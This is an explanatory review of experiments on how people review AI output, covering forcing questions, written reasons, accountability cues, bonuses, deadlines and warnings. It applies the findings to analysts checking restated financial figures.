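AI systems increasingly show a plan before they carry out a task, so reviewers can question the plan before they read a long draft. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing steps based on such plans. Their 214 participants reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or tidying up council meeting minutes. Three of the plans contained a planted error (a wrong step, a missing step, or irrelevant steps) that carried over into the draft.

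One group had no forcing step. A second group had to pick at least one step of the plan and say what the AI had assumed in proposing it, by choosing from a list or writing their own answer. A third had to name the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. The remaining participants did both.

| | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses | Assumptions question | What-if question | Only between these two |
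| False rejections | Assumptions question | No step | None |

The effect size for misses implies a gap of at most about 20 percentage points between the assumptions and what-if groups. But miss rates with either question, or with both, didn't differ significantly from those with no step, which is the comparison that matters to someone deciding whether to add one. Participants still rated the two questions together as more helpful than either alone.

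The paper's two analyses of accuracy also conflict. In the raw comparison, the assumptions group judged most accurately whether an output contained an error. In a statistical model that adjusts for differences between people and tasks, the same group has the lowest accuracy, 33% compared with 52% for people with no step. The model reverses the order of all four groups. It also makes the tasks with planted errors look easier than the others, although people did worse on them in the raw data. Both reversals would follow if the model had counted wrong judgments instead of right ones, and part of the paper's discussion reads as if it had. In that case, people given the assumptions question would have been more accurate than people with no step, though the paper's two tests of that difference also disagree (p = 0.002 and p = 0.33). This evidence alone is too uncertain to justify choosing the assumptions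 question.

Interviews with another 12 people suggest how the question might help. One person skimmed a draft and didn't know how to begin checking it. The question prompted them to go back to a step in the plan, where they noticed that the AI had assumed access to information that wasn't in the source material.

### A reason for every decision

Much stronger evidence for a required step comes from Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*. They ran a randomised experiment during a data science class at an American university. Students had 20 minutes to write a short proposal for a data analysis. GPT-4.1 then gave each of them eight suggestions for improving it, and the researchers had instructed the model to make four of these sound and four flawed:

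| Flawed suggestion | What was wrong with it |
|---|---|
| Add theoretical support | The theory was invented or misapplied, and the references didn't exist |
| Add a data source | The data had nothing to do with the proposal |
| Interpret possible results | The conclusion didn't follow |
| Change the structure | The main hypothesis would come only after long background material |

All students saw the eight suggestions together, along with a note that AI-generated content can include mistakes. One group accepted or rejected each suggestion with a click. The other group also had to write a brief reason for every decision.

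| | Click only (65 students) | Written reason (64 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted flawed suggestions | 65% | 41% |
| Accepted sound suggestions | 81% | 86% |
| Accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |

Students who had to give reasons accepted fewer flawed suggestions of all four kinds. They also accepted slightly more sound ones, but that difference was not significant. Using the same formulas as before, the averages imply that sensitivity rose from 0.49 to 1.31 and the threshold fell from 0.63 to 0.43. Requiring reasons made students considerably better at telling flawed suggestions from sound ones, whereas most of the interventions in earlier sections changed how suspicious people were.

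A third group of 62 students could accept all, reject all or accept some of the suggestions, as in many commercial writing tools. Because of a configuration error, students who chose "some" could then select only one suggestion, so their individual choices are unusable. The group's initial choices are still valid, and 32% of the students accepted everything. This is almost the same as the 31% in the group that clicked on each suggestion separately, so the extra clicks alone probably had little effect.

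The researchers also read the reasons and found many of them shallow. Students who accepted flawed suggestions most often wrote a few words of general approval, such as "worth adding". Others relied on a rule of thumb, for instance that more evidence is always good, or repeated the AI's claims about the benefits.

Some students were right to reject the invented theory but did so for a poor reason. Only 14 of those who rejected it mentioned that something in it was false. Another 18 objected only that it contradicted their argument or was irrelevant to it. A student who rejects whatever contradicts their argument will also reject a sound suggestion to discuss a counterargument.

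Writing reasons takes longer than clicking, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the reasons from that of the extra time. A request for reasons may also hint that something is wrong with the suggestions, although a hint alone should have made students reject more of the sound suggestions too, and they didn't. Students wrote the reasons anonymously in an ungraded exercise, so they didn't have to defend them to anyone.

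Half of the suggestions were flawed, far more than a current model would normally produce. At the same rates of acceptance, students who wrote reasons would beat a policy of accepting everything only if no more than about 81% of the suggestions were sound. For those who only clicked, the limit would be about 65%. So the written reasons helped a good deal, but at these rates they would not be enough for an AI that is right 90% of the time, unless accepting a flawed suggestion costs much more than losing a sound one. (An invented reference in a published paper might well.)

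### When only rejecting takes extra work

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied a task very close to the extraction example. They asked 2,784 Americans, recruited online, to check greenhouse-gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. On each of ten screens, participants saw a table and a figure supposedly from an AI, and were asked whether the figure was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves and planted the errors.

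Half of the participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to type the right value. Neither group had to do anything extra to accept a figure.

People who had to type the value flagged fewer figures, so they missed more wrong ones but rejected fewer right ones. They were slightly more accurate overall in the raw comparison (68% compared with 66%, p = 0.028), but a regression that accounted for differences between participants showed no change in accuracy.

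Beck and colleagues present the drop in corrections mainly as a loss of engagement, but whether it does harm depends on how often the AI is right. They scored only the last seven screens, four of which had wrong figures. With that mix, accuracy can rise only if false rejections fall by more than misses rise. If misses rose by 3 percentage points, for example, false rejections must have fallen by nearly 9 to produce a 2-point gain in accuracy. In a file where 90% of the figures are right, the same changes would prevent many more errors than they caused.

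The typing may have reduced false rejections in two ways. Some people probably accepted a figure they doubted to avoid the work. Others may have looked for the right value and found that the AI's figure was correct. The second would be a real improvement in review, but the results don't show how often either happened.

The study varied or measured several other things:

| Factor | Result |
|---|---|
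| Bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate 10% | No meaningful effect |
| First three figures all wrong instead of all right | No meaningful effect on the other seven |
| Favourable attitude to AI | More misses and lower accuracy |
| Sceptical attitude to AI | Fewer misses, more false rejections and higher accuracy |

The bonus was small, and most people could not expect to win it. Early errors had no effect, which seems to conflict with Bahner and colleagues' finding that people who had experienced an aid's failures watched it more closely. But an early error can make people more careful only if they notice it, and some of Beck and colleagues' participants presumably didn't.

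The result on attitudes also calls for caution, because fewer than half of the participants had answered the survey about AI a week before the task, and the researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random. The AI was also wrong on four of the seven scored figures, so sceptics might lose their advantage with an AI that is usually right.

How often people corrected an error depended heavily on its kind. They corrected 82% of figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of those copied from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They corrected only 31% of figures that broke a rule about what to count, even though the rules appeared at the bottom of every screen. A required step can make people compare two numbers, but it won't give them knowledge they lack. Only 21% of people correctly judged a table where the AI's figure was right but recognising this required knowing two ways of counting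 emissions from purchased electricity.

### Why the two results differ

Students who had to write reasons rejected more flawed suggestions, but people checking emissions figures who had to type a value flagged fewer wrong ones. This may be because the students had to do extra work whichever decision they made, while the people checking emissions had to do it only when they rejected a figure.

Under this explanation, effort required for both decisions cancels out of the formula for the best threshold, because the reviewer can't avoid it by choosing one or the other. Effort required only for rejecting raises the threshold, as having to explain every rejection to the team did in the earlier example.

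| Who has to do extra work | Predicted threshold | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|
| Only people who reject | Higher | More misses, fewer false rejections |
| Only people who accept | Lower | Fewer misses, more false rejections |
| Everyone | Unchanged | No change from effort alone |

Beck and colleagues' result matches the first row. Tao and colleagues' result doesn't match the last row, because their students became much better at telling flawed suggestions from sound ones. So the explanation accounts for why the written reasons didn't discourage rejections, but not for why they improved judgment. Judgment probably improved because it is hard to write a specific reason without reading the suggestion, and once someone has read it, judging it takes little more effort.

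Ghosh and colleagues' experiment also suggests that giving everyone the same extra work isn't enough. Participants had to answer the questions whether or not they accepted the draft, and misses didn't fall significantly compared with having no such step. The questions were about the AI's plan, while Tao and colleagues asked students to defend their own decision about each suggestion.

The two studies differ in other ways that could matter as much. Typing a number is a different task from explaining a judgment. The students were also revising their own work and knew what they wanted it to say, while the online participants were checking strangers' tables. And the students who only clicked had more room to improve. Even those who didn't accept everything typically spent about two minutes on all eight suggestions, or 15 seconds on each, while Beck and colleagues' participants averaged 48 seconds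 on each of the later tables.

An experiment could settle the question by giving four groups the same outputs and requiring a written reason from everyone in the first group, only from those who accept an output in the second, only from those who reject it in the third, and from nobody in the fourth. None of these studies did that. Until one does, it is safest to avoid steps that make accepting more work than rejecting, or the reverse, unless the owner wants to shift the threshold. Beck and colleagues suggest dividing the job so that one group flags wrong figures and another corrects them.

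### A form for restated figures

The extraction system's owner could require the following form for each restated figure. The entries are invented.

| Question | A figure the reviewer accepts | A figure the reviewer changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What does the following year's report give for this item, and on which page? | 88 million, p. 61 | 398 million, p. 96 |
| 2. The software now shows its figure. Does it match? | Yes, 88 million | No, 412 million |
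| 3. Do you accept it, change it, or pass it to a colleague? | Accept | Change to 398 million |
| 4. What in the report decided it? | The column heading says "restated", and the earlier report had 91 million | The note on p. 97 says the company had counted some sales twice |

Question 1 makes reviewers decide before they see the software's answer. Only 40 of the 200 figures in the file are restated, which limits the extra work. Since everyone types a value, changing a figure takes hardly any more effort than accepting it. Question 4 requires a reason for either choice, and "looks right" isn't enough. Tao and colleagues recommend combining written reasons with prompts about what to evaluate and what evidence to look for, but neither they nor anyone else has tested this form.

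Reviewers can still fill it in by rote. Most of the warning signs appeared in the students' reasons:

| Sign in the completed forms | What happened in Tao and colleagues' experiment |
|---|---|
| The same reason appears again and again | Some students wrote "Not really necessary" for every flawed suggestion |
| The reason would fit any output | General approval was the most common reason for accepting flawed suggestions |
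| The reason repeats the AI's wording | Students who accepted the unsuitable structure often repeated its promise of better flow |
| The reviewer accepts everything, and quickly | Students who wrote reasons but accepted all eight suggestions typically took about two minutes, while the others took about five |

None of these signs proves that a reviewer was careless. A short reason can follow careful thought, and a reviewer may accept everything in a file because it is all correct. Page numbers are easier to check. If a reviewer enters page 61 and the item isn't there, they probably didn't look.

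Whoever checks the forms should include some where the reviewer decided correctly. A reviewer who changed 412 million to 398 million because the first figure "seemed too high" was right this time, but will probably also change high figures that are correct.

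## Accountability, bonuses and time pressure

Reviewers will probably fill in that form more carefully if they expect someone to read it. The owner of the extraction system could also have analysts explain their decisions to a colleague, pay them for accuracy, or give them more time. These changes can lead analysts to look harder or for longer, but they don't show them where the errors are.

### Having a duty and having to explain

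An organisation could tell its analysts either of these things:

> You are responsible for the figures in this file.

> On Friday, a colleague will ask you how you checked some of these figures.

The two messages sound alike, but only the one about Friday tells analysts to expect a conversation. Wilkins (2019), *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, a master's thesis on people working with automated systems, treats responsibility as an obligation fixed in advance. In this sense, an analyst can be responsible for a file that nobody opens again. Accountability is being prepared to explain one's actions, judgments or omissions to people who matter. An accountability cue is any signal that reviewers will have to explain or answer for their decisions.

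Wilkins tested whether such a cue works when no authority figure is present. Forty people played a computer simulation in which they could share resources with an automated agent. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed significantly in how much they shared and in the players' and the agent's scores, but not in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. Either the expected interview or the belief that someone was recording the game may have caused the differences.

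### The flight-simulator experiments

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick ran many of the early experiments on automation bias. They hoped accountability would reduce this bias because other researchers had found that it reduces many others. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) describes parallel experiments in which students and commercial pilots flew simulated flights with automated aids. In both, people who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made significantly fewer errors. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports the same for people who felt accountable for their accuracy or performance.

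Feeling accountable is different from receiving an accountability cue, though. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues also varied the accountability demands they placed on the pilots, and reported that these demands had no significant effect on performance. The link with felt accountability came from an analysis they added afterwards. Conscientious pilots may feel accountable and check their instruments regardless of what they are told.

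A flight-simulator experiment with students, published by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in 2000, gives better evidence that a cue can work. Making people accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions reduced automation bias, and Wilkins's summary adds that errors of both omission and commission fell. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) reports the same finding in almost the same words, and contrasts it with greater proficiency with AI, which did not reliably help. Current advice on accountability therefore still seems to depend heavily on a 25-year-old experiment.

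Telling people that they had to check the aid had less effect in the same laboratory. In an experiment with 144 students, described in Skitka's report for NASA, researchers told some students that they could check the aid's recommendations against their instruments and others that they must. Students who could check followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong recommendations, and those who had to check followed 3.31, but the difference was not significant. Making two people responsible for monitoring the instruments instead of one didn't help either.

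In another experiment in the report, students who said the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. That fits the idea that automation weakens people's sense of responsibility. But the students answered after their flights, so they may have been describing their behavior rather than its cause.

Accountability may help most when the decision aid is poor. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students did a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Those with the less accurate aid made more errors, but accountability eliminated this difference.

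### A hiring experiment with no effect of responsibility

In *Check the box!*, Cordula Kupfer and colleagues tested the effect of a statement of responsibility on 93 participants, mostly psychology students, who acted as recruiters. In each of two rounds, participants had up to ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants. A dashboard rated the applicants, but the researchers had planted three errors in each round. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it did not recognise an academic title. Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' pages.

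All participants read how to use the dashboard. One group also read how the AI had produced the ratings and that similar systems make errors. Another group read that European data-protection law gives applicants the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, and that "You are responsible for the selection decision." This group also expected to answer questions about its reasoning afterwards, so its instructions combined a duty with an accountability cue. Both of these groups read that they had to verify the ratings.

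| Average per person | Basic instructions (28 people) | Information about errors (33) | Responsibility (32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail pages opened, round 1 | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Detail pages opened, round 2 | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Seconds on applicants' pages, round 1 | 310 | 231 | 286 |
| Seconds on applicants' pages, round 2 | 344 | 337 | 334 |
| Suitable applicants chosen (of 5), round 1 | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
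| Suitable applicants chosen (of 5), round 2 | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

People who had read about errors opened significantly more detail pages than the basic group in the first round. In the second round, they looked significantly more at records of applicants' chatbot conversations. The responsibility group did not differ significantly from the basic group on any measure of checking.

People who had read about errors opened more pages, but they didn't spend more time on them overall or choose significantly better applicants. They still rated their own decisions higher, at 4.26 out of 5, compared with 3.72 in the basic group.

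The failure of the responsibility text is also less conclusive than it looks. In the first round, the 95% confidence interval for its effect runs from about 4 fewer pages to 8 more, so the text could have doubled the number of pages people opened. Every group chose more than four of the five suitable applicants on average, which left little room for improvement. Kupfer and colleagues point out that people in a laboratory may expect someone to evaluate them regardless of their instructions. The text also promised questions without specifying who would ask them or what a good answer would contain.

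The text did affect what people said about their checking. The responsibility group agreed more strongly that they had checked the ratings because they felt responsible under the law (3.50 out of 5, compared with 2.64), although they had not measurably checked more. Reviewers surveyed by an organisation could likewise say that they check because they feel responsible, even if such a text has not made them check more.

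### When following the AI is easier to defend

People who expect to justify a decision may think harder about it, or they may look for the decision that is easiest to justify. According to Wilkins, a 1999 review by Lerner and Tetlock found that accountability usually helps most when people learn about it before they decide and don't know their audience. Wilkins also describes a 1983 study by Tetlock in which people who expected to justify their views to someone with a different position either thought about the issue in a more complex way or shifted their views.

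An analyst who knows that the manager chose the extraction software and is proud of it can please the manager by accepting its figures. If the analyst doesn't know what the manager wants, they have to prepare for objections from either side. Timing also matters, because someone who learns only after deciding that they must explain the decision can do little except defend it.

Nobody has established how far this applies to advice from AI. Busuioc and Alon-Barkat's *Can accountability moderate decision-makers’ biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?* describes a planned experiment on the question. In an earlier survey experiment in the Netherlands, they had found that people followed algorithmic advice selectively, when it matched their stereotypes. They planned to repeat that experiment, randomly assigning participants either to be made accountable before deciding or to a control group.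 Their conference abstract gives no results.

Accountability can also push people towards the AI's answer. *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) quotes an example from the legal scholar Harry Surden. A judge releases a defendant whom software has rated as high-risk, and the defendant commits another crime. The score is on record, so critics can ask why the judge ignored it, whereas a judge who follows the score can point to it if anything goes wrong. Defensive deference means following the AI because that is easier to defend, whatever one believes about the case.

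The formula for the best threshold shows how the effect depends on which errors people have to explain. Suppose the extraction system is right 90% of the time, all four values and costs equal 1, and having to explain an error adds 2 to its cost for the reviewer. If reviewers have to explain only false rejections, β is 9 × (1 + 3)/(1 + 1) = 18. The table assumes that reviewers have Reviewer A's sensitivity, 2.17, and choose the threshold that suits them best.

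| Errors the reviewer has to explain | β | Rejects a figure if the chance that it is wrong is at least | Wrong figures caught (of 20) | Right figures rejected (of 180) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds | 9 | 50% | 10 or 11 | 3 |
| Only false rejections | 18 | 67% | 8 | 1 or 2 |
| Only misses | 4.5 | 33% | 13 | 7 |

Every row leaves between 12 and 14 errors in the file, but the split between misses and false rejections changes. Reviewers who have to explain only false rejections let 12 wrong figures through, compared with 7 for those who have to explain only misses. Having to explain both kinds gives reviewers more reason to look carefully without changing their threshold for rejecting a figure.

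A rule that covers both wrongly overriding an AI and wrongly accepting its output may in practice apply only to overrides, because a manager can see and ask about a figure that an analyst changed, while a wrong figure that the analyst accepted looks like all the others. Legal liability can work the same way. If a hospital keeps the AI's reading of a scan in the patient's file, a lawyer can later show that the radiologist overruled a correct warning. Ozer and colleagues mention a school therapist who told The New Yorker that, because of potential liability, he would be unlikely to go against an AI's evaluation that a student might be suicidal.

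Albright's 2023 study of bail in Kentucky offers some evidence from real decisions. According to Ozer and colleagues' summary, a lenient recommendation from an algorithm made a lenient decision about 50% more likely in marginal cases. Albright attributes the increase to judges expecting less blame for a bad outcome if they followed the recommendation. The increase doesn't prove that explanation, since judges may also follow a recommendation because they find it informative.

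### Who gets the blame

Defensive deference depends on what reviewers expect to happen to them. Experimental results conflict on whether an AI actually protects them from blame.

Ozer and colleagues had about 2,800 Americans read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian. Participants placed 9% more blame on a judge who had followed an algorithm's advice than on one who had decided alone, and 6% more on one who had rejected the advice. These differences were small and disappeared in a later sample. Participants also blamed the algorithm, but this didn't reduce the blame they placed on the judge. Following the algorithm therefore didn't protect judges from blame, though judges who expect it to may still defer.

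Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) found in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* that people can get more of the blame when they work with an AI. In four studies with about 1,800 people, participants considered a harmful mistake by a bank's lending team, such as discrimination against applicants, without knowing which team member had caused it. They assigned 7 to 14 points more responsibility (out of 100) to a person whose teammate was an AI than to one whose teammate was human. They did so even when they imagined being that person. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to people seeing an AI as less autonomous, which makes the human seem like the one who had a choice.

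But in experiments described in *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2022), people held a human less responsible for a racially biased decision when an AI had advised that person. Advice from another human reduced responsibility by about as much. The difference between advising and teamwork could matter here, because an adviser leaves the decision to someone else, while either member of a team might have caused its mistake.

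These participants all judged invented cases, and an analyst is more likely to worry about a manager or a client than about the general public. A manager can remove some of the uncertainty beforehand by telling analysts that relying on the software won't excuse a wrong figure, and that nobody will penalise them for a change they can support with evidence.

### Bonuses with feedback

Paying reviewers for accuracy should help if they accept wrong output because they have too little reason to check it. Shaw and Nave tested this in their third experiment. They gave 450 people seven puzzles, with a chatbot available on all but one, chosen at random. The chatbot gave a wrong answer about half the time. For each right answer, 238 participants earned $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery. They also learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. The other 212 got neither the bonus nor the feedback.

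| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a wrong answer after asking the chatbot | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Rejected a right answer after asking the chatbot | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Solved the puzzle without a chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Solved the puzzle with a chatbot that was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Solved the puzzle with a chatbot that was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

(The last two rows include people who had the chatbot available but didn't ask it.)

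People with the bonus and feedback rejected twice as many wrong answers and fewer right ones, so they had become better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. The rejection rates imply that sensitivity rose from 0.31 to 1.22, while the threshold fell from 1.00 to 0.81. At these rates, people with the bonus and feedback would do better than if they accepted every answer, as long as the chatbot was right no more than about 84% of the time. For the others, the limit would be about 62%. Both limits are probably too high, because someone who rejects a wrong answer to an open-ended puzzle may replace it with another wrong one.

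The chatbot's answer still had a large influence. People with the bonus and feedback who used the chatbot on at least two puzzles answered correctly 84.8% of the time when it was right and 40.6% of the time when it was wrong, a gap of 44 points. Without the bonus and feedback, the gap was 50 points.

The bonus and feedback mainly made people better at solving puzzles, which helps to explain why the gap narrowed so little. They raised accuracy by 22 points on the puzzle without a chatbot, but by only 15 points when the chatbot was wrong. Compared with having no chatbot, having one that was wrong lowered accuracy by 12 points without the bonus and feedback and by 19 points with them. The difference between those losses could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the bonus and feedback made a wrong chatbot less harmful relative to working alone.

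Because participants received the bonus and feedback together, it is unclear which of them helped. The money could have made people try harder, while the feedback could have taught them that the chatbot or their own first guesses were often wrong. The feedback may have mattered more, since Beck and colleagues found no meaningful effect of a small bonus, and the bonus in Recchia and colleagues' study didn't stop people from becoming more confident in wrong answers. Separating the two effects would require one group that receives only the bonus and another that receives only the feedback.

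Immediate feedback is also hard to provide at work, because an organisation that already knew the right answer wouldn't need anyone to review the AI's answer. A manager could have a specialist check a sample of figures and give analysts the results a few days later, but Shaw and Nave's participants got theirs within moments.

Differences between people might show whether reviewers lack motivation or ability. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who scored higher on a two-minute intelligence test were less likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers once they had consulted it. People who enjoy effortful thinking consulted it less often, but when they did, they were not reliably better at resisting its wrong answers. These results point to a lack of ability, but in the second experiment neither trait predicted how often people followed the chatbot. Trust in AI predicted this in both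 experiments.

### Deadlines and penalties

A reviewer with too little time might accept whatever the AI proposes. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, 228 people had 30 seconds for each puzzle and 257 had no time limit.

| | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Asked the chatbot | 54% | 50% |
| Followed its right answers | 80% | 67% |
| Followed its wrong answers | 75% | 72% |
| Solved the puzzle without a chatbot | 47% | 33% |
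| Regular users, chatbot right | 80% | 71% |
| Regular users, chatbot wrong | 20% | 12% |

(Regular users asked the chatbot on at least two puzzles, and the last two rows give the share they solved.)

The deadline made people less accurate, but it did not make them defer more. They followed right answers less often, perhaps partly because Shaw and Nave counted running out of time as a wrong answer. For regular users, correct chatbot answers offset much of the deadline's harm. They solved 71% of the puzzles the chatbot got right within the 30 seconds allowed.

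A deadline could increase deference more in many workplaces than it did in Shaw and Nave's study. Participants in the study had to spend some of their 30 seconds asking the chatbot and reading its reply, whereas an analyst whose screen already shows the software's figure saves time by accepting it.

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, tested both a deadline and a financial penalty. Their 302 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, a task on which people are right only about 55% of the time. The experiment used the judge-advisor design, and the AI was wrong on half of the 24 reviews. Each participant judged eight reviews under each of three rules:

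| Rule | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus only | Gain $0.50 | No change |
| Penalty | Gain $0.50 | Lose $0.80 |
| Deadline | Gain $0.50 if given within 30 seconds | No change |

A third of the participants saw only the AI's answer. Another third also saw highlighted words that had influenced it, and the rest saw an explanation written by ChatGPT, which could have generated one for either answer.

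Haduong and Smith expected the penalty to improve people's use of the advice, but it often had the opposite effect. Relative self-reliance (correctly keeping one's own answer when the AI is wrong) fell by 6% in the group without explanations and by 8% in the group with ChatGPT's explanations. People in the ChatGPT group also became 5% less likely to switch from a wrong answer to the AI's right one. These changes are small and vary between groups, so they are stronger evidence that the penalty didn't help than that it did harm.

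The deadline had a stronger effect. It made people who saw ChatGPT's explanations significantly worse at both resisting wrong advice and taking right advice. They had 30 seconds for each review, which was the average time people took under the other two rules, but they used only 20 on average.

The penalty raised the difference between a right and a wrong answer from $0.50 to $1.30, but it gave people no better way to recognise a fake review. They also got no feedback after the two practice reviews. Shaw and Nave's puzzles were different, because people could solve many of them by thinking for longer. More motivation is therefore most likely to help when effort can reveal the error, as it can for an analyst with access to the source report. It is less likely to help when reviewers lack the necessary knowledge. (Every rule in Haduong and Smith's experiment included a bonus, so it can't show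 what would have happened without one.)

Haduong and Smith also describe a 2023 survey by Gazit and colleagues that found the pressure of responsibility overrode managers' logical reasoning and made their reliance on AI less appropriate. This finding is based on what the managers said they would do rather than on observed behavior.

### A cue for the analysts

For the analysts who check restated figures, effort can reveal most errors, because the following year's report is available. The owner of the extraction system could give them this notice before they start:

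> Next week, a colleague from another team will pick five of the 40 restated figures in your file at random and ask you to show how you checked them and which pages you used. You may accept or change any figure. If you checked the right pages and still made a mistake, we won't hold it against you.

The wording is untested, but it avoids several of the problems described above. Analysts learn about the conversation before they decide, and they don't know what the colleague thinks of the software. Because the choice is random, accepting a figure doesn't protect them from questions. The notice focuses on how analysts check because, according to research cited by Kupfer and colleagues, people perform better when they are responsible for how they decide than for the outcome.

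It also takes little of the colleague's time, because they discuss only five figures instead of 40, and each figure still has a one-in-eight chance of being chosen. The owner should leave enough time for the review, since an analyst with 30 seconds per figure can't open two annual reports.

Kupfer and colleagues' results give little reason to expect that telling analysts "You are responsible for the figures in this file" would make them check more. Telling them "Be ready to explain any figure you change" would be worse, because they could avoid the explanation by accepting every figure. A bonus for having few known errors could also backfire, because analysts would lose money whenever someone discovered a mistake and might stop reporting their own.

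If the notice leads to defensive deference, analysts will change fewer figures, but later corrections will reveal as many errors as before. Analysts may also start to justify accepted figures by saying that the software produced them, or ask beforehand what answer the colleague expects. If the notice makes analysts too suspicious, the colleague will find more changes to figures that already matched the report.

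Analysts may also open the source pages only after the colleague has named the five figures, which would be visible in the software's log. In that case, they are preparing for the conversation rather than checking the file.

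## Overcorrection, lost time and how to test instructions

Analysts who expect to be questioned about their checking, or who have read that the software makes mistakes, may start to reject correct figures. This overcorrection is easy to overlook because a manager is more likely to hear about a wrong figure that got through than about a correct one that an analyst changed.

### Suspicion that spreads to correct output

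Research on misinformation shows how a general warning can make people overcorrect. People normally assume that what others tell them is true. According to *A digital media literacy intervention for older adults*, people got better at recognising false messages but worse at recognising true ones when experimenters made them suspicious of the sender.

Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, found the same trade-off with real campaign methods. They showed 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong a fact-check, tips for spotting fake news, news coverage of misinformation, or none of these. In the United States and Poland, almost all versions reduced belief in false claims, and almost all reduced belief in true ones too. In Hong Kong the effects were in the same direction but not significant.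 The researchers also tested new versions they had written to avoid this side effect, such as tips about biased news instead of fake news, but these did no better.

*A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism* reports that tips about health news made people more suspicious of accurate cancer news. It recommends adding tips about what to trust. The owner of the extraction system could likewise tell analysts which figures the system almost always gets right.

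Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a similar text about AI. They gave 36 Estonian students in their last year of school eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's answers, half of which were wrong. Beforehand, one group read a general introduction to ChatGPT, and the other also read about how it works, where it fails and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of its mistakes.

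| | Introduction only (17 students) | Introduction and limitations (19) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong answers | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Rejected right answers | 19.1% | 36.8% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Threshold (c) | 0.51 | 0.15 |

The fall in misses was not significant, but the rise in false rejections was (p = 0.025). The last two rows, calculated from the averages, suggest that the longer text made students more suspicious without making them better at finding the wrong answers. With so few students, the apparent loss of sensitivity could be due to chance.

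Thinking for longer didn't solve the problem either, because students who spent longer on ChatGPT's answers rejected more of them, whether the answers were right or wrong. Students rejected wrong answers 69 times, but then solved the puzzle themselves only 22 times.

An explicit instruction to be sceptical did no better in Peters and Scharlau (2025), *Interacting with fallible AI*. The 131 participants classified images, such as photographs that might be real or AI-generated, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI. The advice became much worse for part of the second session. Some participants had been told to stay sceptical and review each piece of advice, while others received neutral instructions. Overall, the sceptical instruction tended to make classifications worse, though it should have helped most when the advice was bad.

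Bo and colleagues tried withholding the AI's final answer, so that people had to work it out from the explanation. On the logic questions, people resisted wrong advice more often. They also seemed to reject correct advice more often, though that increase was not significant.

Warnings sometimes reduce deference to AI errors. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in which people sorted images of invented tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common. A simulated AI offered suggestions that contained systematic errors. People followed its wrong suggestions less often when told that it was wrong 20% of the time than when told that it was right 80% of the time. A general warning about errors and bias also helped, but people who had the AI and the warning still made more errors than people working without AI.

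As with Bo and colleagues' disclaimer, the difference may lie in how easily people could check. Anyone who looked at the sample could see which colour was more common. Puppart and Aru's students had to solve a puzzle to find out whether their doubts were justified, and Peters and Scharlau's participants often had no way to find out.

### After people see the AI fail

Even without a warning, people may lose confidence in an AI when they see it make a mistake. Early research on algorithm aversion found that people abandoned simple algorithms after minor errors and judged them more harshly than human advisers who also made errors.

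Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) looked for this with generative AI in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI to draw a diagram from a written prompt. One, three or five of the attempts failed. Participants then said how much they would pay to use the AI on a new diagram, with a $0.50 reward if it succeeded.

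| Failures seen (of 10) | Average bid | Expected reward at the success rate seen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

People bid less after seeing more errors, but their bids fell by only 6 cents while the expected reward fell by 20 cents, so they underreacted to the additional errors. They undervalued the AI most when it was most accurate. The last column is only a rough guide, because participants had to write their own prompts and may have doubted their ability to do so. The experiment also had no human adviser for comparison, so it can't show whether people judge an AI's errors more harshly than a person's.

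Seeing an AI fail does not reliably make people averse to it. Anthis and colleagues expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones, but found no significant difference. Peters and Scharlau's participants reported more trust after the period of bad advice than before it, perhaps because the advice had improved again.

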